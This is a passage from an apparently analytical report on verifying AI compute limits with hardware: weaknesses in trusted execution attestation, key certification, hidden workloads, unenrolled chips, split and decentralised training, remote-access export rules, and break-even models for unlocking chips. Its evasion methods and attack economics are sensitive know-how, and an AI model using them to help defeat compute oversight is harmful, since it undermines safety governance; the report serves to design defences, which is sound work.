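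The assumption that the parties won't collude is easier to miss. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a system in which the owner of an AI model, the owner of the data and the cloud company distrust one another, so each has a reason to check the others. If a government controls all three, those checks disappear, even though the hardware is the same.

A domestic reporting rule falls somewhere in between. The cloud company holds the machines, but it is unlikely to persuade Nvidia to help it cheat. Confidential computing has limits even in ordinary commercial use. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2025), considers it a useful extra layer of defence but not secure enough against a hostile administrator who makes targeted, active attacks. It also notes the lack of security certifications.

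### What researchers broke in 2025 and 2026

The most important physical attack for AI governance is TEE.fail, which researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published in October 2025. It broke the confidentiality of protected memory on current Intel and AMD server processors and exposed the keys that sign attestations. The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system, both of which a chip owner already has. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that the attack also breaks Nvidia's GPU attestation, because that depends on the TEE in the main processor.

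Neither vendor disputed the result. AMD classed physical attacks as out of scope in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no mitigation. Intel likewise kept its existing exclusion in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD referred readers to its 2020 table, but the closest row covers corrupting memory in a running machine, whereas these researchers read memory contents. When no row names an attack, it is safer for a designer to ask the vendor than to assume the attack is covered.

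TEE.fail also weakens an argument that physical attacks take too long to matter on a large scale. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes it as a low-cost attack that takes three minutes. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, puts the equipment at about $1,000, which is the whole budget of an attacker at RAND's lowest level. At three minutes each, 10,000 servers would take one person 500 hours, or about three weeks without a break. Preparation and access to each server would add time, perhaps a lot, but the total would still be far less than for editing off-switch circuits, which takes months per chip in the earlier example.

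Two related attacks from the same year, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on machines with an older type of memory, and the vendors again classed them as out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the same of another group's attack, which requires physical access to the motherboard and could compromise the secrecy and integrity of protected virtual machines. Wilke's doctoral thesis traces several weaknesses to a design choice shared by current TEEs, which encrypt memory without fully checking that it is unaltered and up to date. If that is right, more attacks of this sort are likely until the vendors change the design.

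Vendors sometimes fix problems that their threat models exclude. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack that could let someone run their own code on the security processor, which everything else depends on. AMD placed the attack outside its threat model but released mitigations in December 2025. An exclusion still means that the vendor hasn't committed to a fix, so a verifier can't plan on getting one.

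Some attacks fall within the vendor's threat model. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, an attack that let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestation reports. The attacker had to control the motherboard's firmware, which AMD explicitly treats as untrusted. Fabricked is arguably worse for commercial customers than TEE.fail, because it defeated a protection that AMD had promised.

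Two tools, TDXRay and SNPeek, showed that a hostile host could use side channels to learn about a protected program from its pattern of activity. AMD classed the techniques in both as known, documented and out of scope, though for SNPeek it also pointed to protections in its newer Zen 5 processors.

There is less published work on the GPUs themselves. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 conference presentation, found that Nvidia's system encrypts the main contents of messages between processor and GPU but not always the information around them. It still calls the system a major step forward. The small number of published GPU attacks may mean that these chips are more secure, or that outsiders find them hard to study.

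### The trusted computing base

An attestation depends on the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and other software that must work correctly for the report to be true. The base starts with the root of trust and also includes the memory encryption, the security processor's firmware and the chip's microcode, the low-level instructions that control how the processor works. With an Nvidia GPU, it includes another company's processor as well.

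A verifier relies on the base in this order:

1. The hardware isolates the protected program, so that the owner cannot change it.
2. The security firmware measures the program and keeps the signing key secret.
3. The firmware adds its own version number to the report and signs it.
4. The verifier rejects versions with known flaws.

The last check is easy to get wrong because flawed firmware may report a false version. Trail of Bits, a security company, found this mistake when it audited WhatsApp's Private Processing, which uses AMD and Nvidia TEEs to run AI features on users' messages without letting WhatsApp's owner, Meta, read them. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), WhatsApp's system relied on the patch level in the attestation report, so an attacker with old, compromised firmware could have reported an up-to-date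 patch level. Meta now checks the patch level in a certificate signed by AMD, which the firmware cannot forge, and WhatsApp's app refuses versions that are too old.

A certificate doesn't help against a flaw that nobody has found yet. Unmitigated Risk recounts that in February 2025, Google discovered that AMD processors used an insecure hash when checking microcode signatures, so an attacker could load malicious microcode under SEV-SNP. Until then, every report from an affected machine had been less trustworthy than it looked. A treaty would need a rule for what happens after such a discovery. Gloria Z argues that the verifier should immediately treat machines on the old version as insecure. But if every chip in a country were on that version, the verifier would have no reports it could trust until the owners had patched the chips.

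### What the launch measurement covers

Suppose that the trusted computing base is sound. The report still describes only what the chip measured. Many systems combine the measurements in a register that software can add to but not rewrite:

1. The register starts at a fixed value *R*<sub>0</sub>.
2. Before each component *c*<sub>i</sub> runs, the system updates the register to *R*<sub>i</sub> = H(*R*<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ H(*c*<sub>i</sub>)), where H is the hash function.
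3. After *n* components, the chip signs *R*<sub>n</sub>, and the verifier compares it with the value for the approved software.

Changing any component or the loading order changes *R*<sub>n</sub>. But if the program later reads a settings file *e* that was not among the components, *R*<sub>n</sub> does not depend on *e*, so the owner can change how the program behaves without breaking the hash or the signature.

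The WhatsApp audit found two gaps of this kind. The system loaded configuration files after taking the measurement, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used these files to run extra code, such as code that copied every message. The attestation would still have passed. The measurement also left out the tables that describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. A malicious hypervisor could have supplied false tables to add fake devices with access to protected memory. Meta now restricts what the configuration files may contain and checks the hardware tables as the machine starts.

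A third finding was that the reports contained no nonce, so someone who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and keys and posed as a genuine server indefinitely. Meta fixed this by tying each report to a random value from the user's connection.

Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reports that the audit took 12 weeks of work and found 28 issues: 8 of high severity, 4 medium, 4 low and 12 informational. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 completely and 4 partly, and gave reasons for leaving the other 8, all of them low or informational. Encouragingly, nearly all the serious problems had practical solutions, but a company with Meta's resources still had eight high-severity flaws in a system whose purpose was to withstand its own staff. Trail of Bits expects other TEE systems to repeat these mistakes.

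In a system that enforces AI rules, the missing setting could be the one that chooses which model to load or switches off a safety filter. The model's fingerprint can also omit important details. Six weights can fill a 2×3 matrix or a 3×2 matrix, so if the hash covers only the six numbers in order, two different models will match. Gloria Z warns of this problem where developers leave out structural details to keep a model's design secret. Another risk is hashing the weights before the software converts them to a different numerical format.

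A complete launch measurement can also go out of date. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the operating system after startup may be able to replace files that the chip has already measured. Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, reduces the problem with a small program that runs first, enforces a measured configuration file and adds the GPUs' own attestations to the report. The report still describes only one virtual machine, and the owner may be running others.

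The verifier also has to know what code the approved hash represents. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the published source code and checks that it gets an identical program. Without this, whoever compiles the program could add something that isn't in the source code. Trail of Bits reports that Meta has made progress towards reproducible builds but finds full reproducibility difficult. A treaty's monitoring software would need reproducibility at least as much as Meta's software does.

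### Who certifies the keys

The verifier has to know that the key signing a report belongs to a real chip. On commercial hardware, the vendor vouches for it:

1. The vendor runs a certificate authority, whose master key every verifier accepts.
2. The authority signs a certificate for a key inside each genuine chip.
3. That key certifies the attestation key, which signs the reports.
4. The verifier follows the signatures back to the vendor's master key.

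None of these steps requires a chip to exist. Anyone who controls the certificate authority could generate a key on a laptop, certify it as belonging to a genuine chip and use it to sign a report with any measurement they liked, and every check would succeed. Gloria Z regards this as the hardest part of TEE hardware to accept, and there is no settled solution.

Either side of a treaty could exploit trust in a vendor's certificates. A vendor that colluded with the owner could certify imaginary chips that appear to do only permitted work while the real ones do something else. A vendor that colluded with the verifier's government could falsely certify a machine as neutral, and an owner who trusted the machine might send it secret models for inspection. AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all American, so China would have an obvious reason to distrust their certificates, as the US would with Huawei's.

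Stealing a key from a genuine chip has a similar effect, which is why TEE.fail matters here. If the verifier accepts any chip that the vendor has certified, an attacker with one stolen key can pass off any number of machines as genuine. If inspectors have instead recorded each chip's public key in a registry, the attacker can use a stolen key to impersonate only the chip it came from. Checking the registry would also reveal a certificate for a chip that no inspector has seen. Meta took a step in this direction by adding controls on which processors its system trusts, after the audit pointed out the risk of physical attacks.

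Gloria Z suggests using more than one key to spread trust over several parties, or deriving each chip's key from a physically unclonable function. Either way, someone still has to record which public key belongs to which chip, and both sides have to trust the record.

### The case for reuse

Despite these problems, reusing commercial hardware has one large advantage over the new designs in the previous section because the hardware is already on sale. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin platforms all support confidential computing. NVIDIA also reports that AI models can answer requests at up to 98 per cent of normal speed with the protection on. Ansari objected in April 2026 that GPU confidential computing did not yet support several GPUs together, but Nertney and Mandakolathur had already described a virtual machine with eight. Eight GPUs can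 run many models but are far too few to train a frontier model.

Commercial demand also funds improvements. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil have all published designs for private AI services that use TEEs. A user's app checks the attestation before sending any data, and Gloria Z points out that a treaty auditor could run almost the same check without seeing the data. If companies build and maintain this system for their customers, governments only have to add whatever else the rule requires.

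How much this helps depends on the weakness. Pattern Labs and Anthropic separate systemic risks, which come with the hardware and the vendor, from introduced risks, which come from how a company sets up its own service. Gaps in a measurement are introduced risks, and the WhatsApp audit shows that a company will pay to find and close them. Attacks on the memory connection and false certificates are systemic risks. Gloria Z doubts that companies gain much from protecting a product against extreme adversaries, and AMD's and Intel's responses to TEE.fail are consistent with that view.

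However, commercial customers may start to want stronger physical protection. NVIDIA now publishes a design for AI developers who want to run their models on customers' own machines without revealing the models. The customer holds the hardware, as a chip owner would under a treaty, although a business customer usually has far less skill and less to gain from attacking it. RAND's two highest security levels for model weights also call for TEEs that resist physical attack. AI developers who want to protect their models from foreign spies therefore need some of the same improvements as a treaty verifier.

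Ansari considers attestation with commercial TEEs achievable in the near term, but says that versions able to resist a state still need research. Today, attestation could sensibly support a domestic rule for cloud companies, or an agreement that also lets inspectors visit and check for tampering. Relying on attestation alone would be a mistake when the state being checked holds the machines.

### Making the hardware easier to audit

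Outsiders know little about the hardware they would be trusting. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to piece together how Nvidia's system works from experiments and incomplete documents. Only the driver that connects the GPU to the operating system was open source, and the paper could offer only informed guesses about some of the other components. A treaty could give an inspector access to the vendor's plans, but everyone else would have to trust the inspector.

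Open designs offer a partial solution. OpenTitan is a published design for a security chip, and Caliptra is a published root of trust that manufacturers can build into larger processors. Both sides of a treaty could test such a design and look for back doors before agreeing to use it. Some open security designs are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks. Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra for flexHEG's separate processor.

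An open root of trust would still leave most of an AI chip secret, including the memory encryption and the GPU's firmware. But inspectors who took apart a sample of chips, as Petrie proposes, could compare the security circuits with an agreed design. These circuits are small enough that a thorough comparison may be feasible. If the design were secret, inspectors would first have to work out what the circuits were supposed to do.

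## Finding evasion that leaves the mechanism intact

Even if every defence described so far works, with no leaked keys, undercounting meters or false attestations, a state could still train a forbidden model on chips that lack the mechanism. An analyst who tests only the device will miss this, so the threat model also needs a test that starts from the policy.

The analyst takes the event that the policy is meant to prevent, assumes that the hardware works perfectly, and looks for ways the event could still happen. Each is possible only if some assumption about the world outside the chip is false. The analyst then looks for evidence that doesn't come from the mechanism and would look different if that assumption were false.

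| Assumption | How it can fail | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A chip's reports cover all its work | The owner runs a second job on the side | Power and network readings, surprise challenges, recomputation |
| Every relevant chip has the mechanism | Older, domestic or gaming chips do the work | Factory and customs records, electricity use, inspections |
| One site or company sees the whole job | The developer splits it up | Records that cloud companies share, network traffic |
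| A chip's user is in the same country as the chip | A foreign customer rents it | Identity and ownership checks, billing records |
| A given amount of computing gives a given capability | Algorithms improve, or developers build on earlier models | Tests of the finished models |

### Work outside the attested environment

Gloria Z points out that an attestation covers only one virtual machine, so the hypervisor could start a second one with a different model and no monitoring. TEEs are isolated from each other, so the first virtual machine cannot detect the second. The owner's declaration would then be incomplete, even if every entry in it were accurate and within the rules.

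The amount of hidden work that matters depends on the size of the data centre. If it has *C* chips that each perform *a* operations per second, and the owner hides a share *u* of the work, the hidden part reaches a limit of *H* operations after a time

*t* = *H*/(*uCa*)

For the earlier example of 10,000 chips with 1 per cent hidden, this gives 10<sup>24</sup>/(0.01 × 10<sup>4</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 116 days, at full speed. At 40 per cent of full speed, which is more typical of real training, it would take 289 days.

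The same formula gives the share of a data centre's capacity that the declarations must cover. If hidden work runs at full speed, the verifier must account for all but 0.3 per cent of capacity to keep that work below 10<sup>24</sup> operations over a year. With 100,000 chips, the verifier must account for all but 0.03 per cent.

Power readings are unlikely to be this precise. At 700 watts per chip, 10,000 chips draw 7 megawatts. The hidden 1 per cent draws only 70 kilowatts, which normal changes in demand could easily hide. Ansari also found no published study of how often power-based detection of AI training raises false alarms. Network readings may help more if the owner has declared that the data centre only runs finished models, because training produces a different pattern of traffic.

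Gloria Z describes two more active checks. In a memory challenge, the verifier has a GPU do a quick calculation at a random moment, using the model it is supposed to have loaded. If the GPU's fast memory holds something else, the answer will come too late. But an owner with spare memory might keep both models loaded. In recomputation, the verifier reruns randomly chosen declared jobs to see whether they needed as much computing as the owner claimed. This should expose a few large invented jobs, but an owner who overstated every job by 1 per cent would be much harder to catch, because running times vary anyway.

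Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. If three independent checks each had a 50 per cent chance of catching the hidden work (an invented rate), at least one would succeed 87.5 per cent of the time. The checks aren't independent if the owner supplies both the power and the network readings, so the verifier needs to control some of the meters. Despite all these checks, Gloria Z lists completeness among the problems with no settled solution, even for a data centre the verifier already knows about.

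### Chips that nobody enrolled

A mechanism built into new chips has no effect on old ones. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s. A training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the EU's threshold, would need about 1,160 H100s running at full speed for 100 days. That is less than 0.01 per cent of the stock, and a run of 10<sup>26</sup> would need less than 0.1 per cent. New chips may displace the old ones at the frontier within several years, but a small remainder of old chips would still be enough to exceed the EU's threshold.

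Gaming chips are another gap. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought many of them and connected them to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. This can be cheaper than buying data-centre chips and can avoid export controls. Exempting gamers from monitoring still seems right, but somebody would have to watch for bulk purchases.

A country can also make its own chips. Ansari cites one assessment that China's chipmaking is generations behind in key areas and another that its domestic chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls speed up the rival's chip development. Unpopular mechanisms on exported chips could plausibly have the same effect.

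A verifier could look for missing chips using a method from nuclear accounting. The number of chips that a factory makes should equal the number in the registry plus those that owners have destroyed or not yet installed. Fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, so the accounting is manageable if the factories share their production records. If they don't, the verifier has to rely on customs data, electricity use and infrared images of the heat from data centres.

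These outside signals work best for large sites. The biggest training runs in 2025 needed well over 100 megawatts, which is difficult to hide, but the 1,160 chips in the example would draw only about 0.8 megawatts before cooling. Power readings alone also can't distinguish AI training from other computing, such as a climate simulation, so an inspector may still have to visit the site.

### Jobs split across sites or providers

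A developer could also spread a large job over several places so that each part looks small. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several data centres that are far apart. In decentralised training, many contributors supply the computers and no single organisation is in charge.

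Distributed training is already normal, and OpenAI and Google have both trained frontier models across more than one data centre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Such a run is not hard to detect, because every site is huge, but a rule that measures each site separately would undercount it. The verifier therefore has to add up each developer's computing across all its sites.

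Compute structuring is harder to detect. It is named after the practice of splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. A developer rents chips from several cloud companies and keeps each part of the run below the threshold, and each company's report would still be accurate. According to one analysis that Ansari cites, a developer could disguise the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, as 58 jobs of 10<sup>22</sup> operations each.

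Splitting a job across sites used to be impractical because the parts had to communicate constantly. In data-parallel training, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, then combines its changes with the other sites' changes. Epoch AI calculates that for a model with 671 billion parameters, combining the changes once over a home internet connection would take about eight days. Doing so after every training step would take 5,000 years in total.

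A training method called DiLoCo lets each site take up to 500 steps between communications, with only a small loss of quality. This undermines mechanisms that limit the connections between chips, because slow connections no longer keep a model small. The loss grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing power, and a simple extrapolation to 10,000 sites suggests that training would need six times as many operations. A developer with eight cloud accounts could probably tolerate the eight-site loss.

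Cloud companies could look for the traffic between the parts, but Kryś and colleagues think this would be difficult unless the companies shared information. One run in 2024 communicated only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could delay the messages further to disguise the pattern. Customer records are probably better evidence. Ansari describes a proposal in which each company adds up a customer's chip-hours and raises a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of the threshold, without looking at the customer's code. Somebody would then have to combine the companies' totals and find out whether several customers are really one.

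### Decentralised training in 2026

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text) over ordinary internet links, and anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave. Much of the policy literature is now out of date because it still judges decentralised training by models with about 10 billion parameters, such as INTELLECT-1 from 2024, which used at most 112 H100s from approved contributors.

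They managed this by sending very little data:

1. Each contributor trains its copy of the model for 30 steps before communicating.
2. From every block of 4,096 changes, it sends only the 64 largest, or one in 64. It saves the rest and adds them to later rounds.
3. Each change takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position, instead of the usual 32 bits.
4. The message is therefore 64 × 32/14, or about 146 times, smaller than a full update.

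For the whole model, that comes to about 2 gigabytes per contributor per round, instead of 288. An upload of that size would barely show up on a data centre's network meter.

Covenant-72B was competitive with older models trained in conventional data centres. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much data. It did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests. An earlier decentralised model with 40 billion parameters scored 24.2 on MMLU, about the same as random guessing.

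A standard estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token. For Covenant-72B this gives about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, almost half of the strict threshold in the draft treaty mentioned earlier and about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Each contributor was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which is far more computing power than a home computer has.

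*Agora* (2026) came closer to that. Its developer, Pluralis Research, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer GPUs. The same estimate gives about 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Each contributor held only one part of the model, and nobody had all of it. This could complicate Shavit's scheme of fingerprinting the model in a chip's memory, because an inspector would find only a fragment and have to link it to the others.

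Decentralised training is still far behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised runs used about a thousandth of the computation of the largest centralised ones. Decentralised runs had been growing 20-fold a year and frontier runs fivefold, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of four each year. At that rate it would close in about five years (Epoch AI says five and a half), but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers will collect enough chips to catch up this decade. The engineering is also unfinished. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), an October survey, finds that most systems still address only one concern at a time, such as distributing the training or splitting up the model.

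A training run can cross a legal threshold without matching the frontier, though. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second at its peak. Epoch AI calculates that a network of that speed could complete a run of about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, twice the EU's threshold, in 100 days. Kryś and colleagues caution that simulating proteins is very different from training AI, so the comparison shows only the rough scale.

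A public training run is easy to find. The Covenant-72B project recruited contributors openly, coordinated them through a blockchain and exchanged updates through one company's storage service, so a regulator trying to stop a similar run would have a point of control to target. Kryś and colleagues warn that a fully peer-to-peer system would have no such point, although no training system had achieved this when they wrote in July 2025. A secret run could not recruit publicly, so gathering thousands of chips would be harder.

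### Remote use and the rule of November 2026

A location check can confirm that a chip is in Malaysia, but not that its user is. A company in Beijing can rent the chip over the internet, and every location report will still be true. US rules generally allowed this until November 2026.

The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS (2026), announced a rule, effective 19 November, to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls on shipping chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

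"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations per second scores 16,000, so the limit is about 750 such chips. At full speed, 750 chips would reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about five months. A patient customer could therefore stay within the limit and train a model above the EU's threshold, though not one near the frontier.

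The drafters anticipated some ways around the limit. Data centres that share resources and balance work as a unified whole count together. An owner who starts with local customers and later switches to Chinese ones needs a licence at that point. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue doing so.

It is less clear what happens if a customer rents 700 chips from each of several unrelated companies. Low-communication training could combine the chips over ordinary internet links, and whether that makes the data centres "linked" may depend on how BIS reads its definition. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the way BIS adds up sites to be key issues in the public comment period, which is open until 19 January 2027.

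The evidence for this rule comes mostly from contracts, billing records and company ownership, with very little from the chip. An attestation could show which program a customer ran, but not who ultimately owned the customer. A front company that fools a chip exporter might also fool a cloud company. However, a cloud company can cut off access as soon as it learns the truth, while an exporter can't easily retrieve a chip.

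### Efficiency gains and fixed thresholds

A limit on computation can miss dangerous runs even if the meter counts every operation correctly, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability. Suppose they reduce it by a factor of three each year (an invented rate). After two years, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations achieves what used to take 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> to keep the limit on capability constant. The hidden 1 per cent from the earlier example also becomes more useful. After one year, it could do in 39 days what used to take 116.

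Frontier training runs are also growing, which creates pressure to raise the threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> so that it continues to single out the most advanced models. He also cites the view that cheap, capable models have already made 10<sup>25</sup> "structurally obsolete". The disagreement is about what the threshold is for. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to regulate only the few leading developers, but not if the aim is to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability.

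Developers can also get more capability without a larger training run. They can use distillation, training a big "teacher" model that they never release and using its answers to train a smaller one that stays below the threshold. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation. A finished model can do better if it computes for longer on each question, and a training meter would not count that computation.

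A rule could require developers to include the teacher's computation in the smaller model's total, and recomputation might help to check their figures. But no record of chip activity shows how capable the resulting model is, so someone has to test the model itself. Ansari concludes that limits on training computation will need continual adjustment and, eventually, evaluations of what models can do. However, an evaluator can only test a model that somebody has declared or discovered.

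### Is it just distributed computing?

Some sceptics think all these gaps have a common cause. Ansari cites Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control over the world's networked computers. Mueller considers this unrealistic at best. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature, and accepts that frontier training could become harder to detect within a decade if distributed methods keep scaling.

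Kryś and colleagues reply that the new methods change where people can use chips but don't reduce how many they need. Large companies can adopt any improvement that volunteers invent, and they have more chips to use it on. Fast memory also remains expensive and accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. The researchers therefore expect export controls to remain useful for the foreseeable future.

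The reply is convincing if the limit applies only to the largest models. A limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is about 200 times the computation used to train Covenant-72B, and exceeding it would require thousands of data-centre chips for months. Regulators can look for those chips without supervising every computer. A limit of 10<sup>24</sup> is only about twice the computation used for Covenant-72B, and enforcing it against volunteers worldwide would require control much closer to what Mueller describes. Epoch AI similarly concludes that decentralised projects limit which models a government can regulate through large data centres. If training keeps getting more efficient, models below the 10<sup>24</sup> limit will become more capable each year.

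## Deciding how much protection is enough

By this stage the analyst has a long list of attacks and evasions, and no designer can afford to stop them all. Someone has to rank them, spend the budget on stopping the worst ones and write down the residual risk (the risk that remains after the chosen defences are in place).

### Ranking the threats

An analyst can rate each threat by its likelihood, its scale (how many chips it affects) and its consequences. Scale needs its own rating because the security goal specifies a number of chips. An attack that could unlock at most 50 chips hardly matters under Petrie's goal of 10,000, even if someone is sure to try it, but it would matter under a goal of 100.

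The table gives rough ratings for an off-switch on exported chips, with smugglers as the main adversary.

| Threat | Likelihood | Scale | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smugglers divert older chips that have no off-switch | High, since they already do it | Tens of thousands of chips or more | The rule fails for those chips |
| Thieves steal the keys that sign licences | Low, if several parties must sign | A whole batch | Every chip in the batch runs without permission |
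| Someone finds a flaw that all the security blocks share | Unknown | A whole generation of chips | The off-switch fails, and nobody can patch it |
| Attackers edit circuits one chip at a time | Low | A few chips | Small |
| Saboteurs cut off licences | Low to medium | One data centre | An honest owner loses days of work |

These likelihoods are judgements, because nobody has data on attacks against a product that doesn't exist yet. Multiplying them as scores would make them look more precise than they are. It is more useful to record the reason for each rating and check whether a plausible change would alter the order of the threats. The shared flaw should stay near the top whatever its likelihood, because its scale is so large. If the adversary were a state, the supply chain would need its own row.

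The ranking also has to compare whole routes to a violation. Baker and colleagues argue that a verification scheme's chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest part, because a rational cheat will choose the route with the lowest risk of detection. Suppose inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of finding altered chips but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre. The overall chance of detection is then about 30 per cent, and better chip inspections won't raise it. Baker and colleagues add that the easiest route to hide may be too expensive to use, and that a cheat could combine small violations across several routes.

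A practical test for when to stop spending on one defence is whether the attack it guards against has become harder than some other attack. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies this test to chip factories. According to the report, even imperfect oversight of production would probably be enough if it made adding a secret back door harder than some other attack on the chips.

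### What the label "tamper-proof" leaves out

O'Gara and colleagues define "tamper-proof" relative to the abilities and budgets of the relevant attackers, so an enclosure could be tamper-proof against smugglers but only tamper-resistant against a state. Ansari criticises the governance literature for treating "tamper-proof" as a property that a chip either has or lacks, without specifying the adversary.

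*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses "tamper-proof" differently, applying it to chips that lose their capabilities when someone tampers with them. It describes these as, in effect, tamper-evident chips with enforcement built in. This definition covers how the chip responds to tampering but not how hard its sensors are to bypass. Two experts could therefore agree on all the facts about an enclosure and still disagree about whether it is tamper-proof.

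The label "tamper-proof" can also lead policymakers to drop other safeguards. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a treaty could do without a chip registry only if the devices were perfectly tamper-proof, could always block violations, and had no competition from chips without the mechanism. The report describes this combination as very unlikely when countries first come to rely on the technology. A government that took "tamper-proof" literally might skip the registry, leaving inspectors without a list of chips to check.

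A more informative claim would be that an attacker with $100 million, full physical access and one year could unlock at most 500 chips. Engineers can test a claim like that, and policymakers can compare it with the goal.

### When an attack pays

For an adversary who wants money, the strength of a mechanism comes down to whether breaking it is profitable. Let *F* be the one-off cost of developing an attack, *c* the further cost of applying it to each chip, and *V* the gain from each unlocked chip. Unlocking *n* chips brings in *nV* and costs *F* + *nc*, so the attack pays when

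*n* > *F*/(*V* − *c*)

provided that *V* is greater than *c*. If *c* is greater, the attacker loses money on every chip and no quantity makes up for it.

Suppose, for illustration, that *F* is $100 million, *c* is $5,000 and *V* is $30,000. Each chip then contributes $25,000 towards the development cost, so the attacker breaks even at 4,000 chips. An owner of 1,000 chips would lose $75 million, while an owner of 10,000 would make $150 million.

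A designer can also work backwards from the goal of making the attack unprofitable. For anyone with up to 10,000 chips, that would mean raising *F* to $250 million or *c* to $20,000. For an owner of 100,000 chips, *F* would have to reach $2.5 billion, but *c* only $29,000. Against adversaries with large stocks, it is therefore usually better to make each chip expensive to unlock than to make the first one very expensive.

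The result depends heavily on *V*, and $30,000 may be far too low. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million per server in late November, five to six times the US price. At eight chips per server, the premium is about $340,000 per chip. If an attacker gained that much from unlocking a chip, the break-even point in the example would fall from 4,000 chips to about 300. The real gain is probably smaller, because $3.4 million is the top of the range and part of the premium pays for smuggling, which the buyer of a locked chip would still have to arrange. Even so, a designer who used the ordinary retail price would badly underestimate the attacker's incentive.

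The formula assumes that the research succeeds. If the research has only a 50% chance of working, and the attacker pays *c* only after a success, the break-even point doubles to 8,000 chips. The formula also works less well for states, because a government that wants a secret lead in AI might value each chip very highly, and market prices would not reflect that value.

### One secret or a few devices

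The cost per chip, *c*, can fall sharply if chips share a secret. Suppose that extracting a key takes $40,000 of laboratory work. If every chip has its own key, *c* is greater than the $30,000 gain per chip and the attack never pays. If all the chips have the same key, the attacker only has to extract it once, so *c* drops to almost nothing and the attack breaks even at about 3,300 chips.

Other owners may need fewer chips to profit. Whoever extracts the shared key can sell or publish it, so the next owner avoids the extraction cost *F* and profits from the first chip. A designer who considers each owner separately will miss this.

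Petrie suggests using different licensing keys for different batches of chips, which limits the damage from a stolen key, and the formula gives a rough batch size. If stealing a key costs $100 million and each chip is worth $30,000, a key for 3,000 chips brings in only $90 million and isn't worth stealing. But a thief who has already bribed one official or broken into one office may get the second key much more cheaply. Separate keys therefore help most if different people guard them in different places.

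Some mechanisms fail even though most of their chips remain secure. O'Gara and colleagues describe this problem for limits on how many chips can exchange data quickly. An owner could use data-parallel training across supposedly separate pods, with a few compromised devices as bridges between them. The owner has to defeat only the bridges, so if there are *m* of them, the attack pays when

*nV* > *F* + *mc*

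where *V* is now the gain per chip from having one large cluster.

Suppose an owner has 20 pods of 256 chips, or 5,120 in all, and needs two bridges per pod. Suppose also that each device costs $1 million to compromise. Defeating an off-switch on every chip would then cost over $5 billion, which nobody would spend to gain $30,000 a chip. Compromising the 40 bridges would cost $40 million. With *F* still at $100 million, the owner would spend $140 million and gain about $154 million. Hardware security that makes an off-switch very strong would therefore not be enough for a cluster limit.

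### How many chips to inspect

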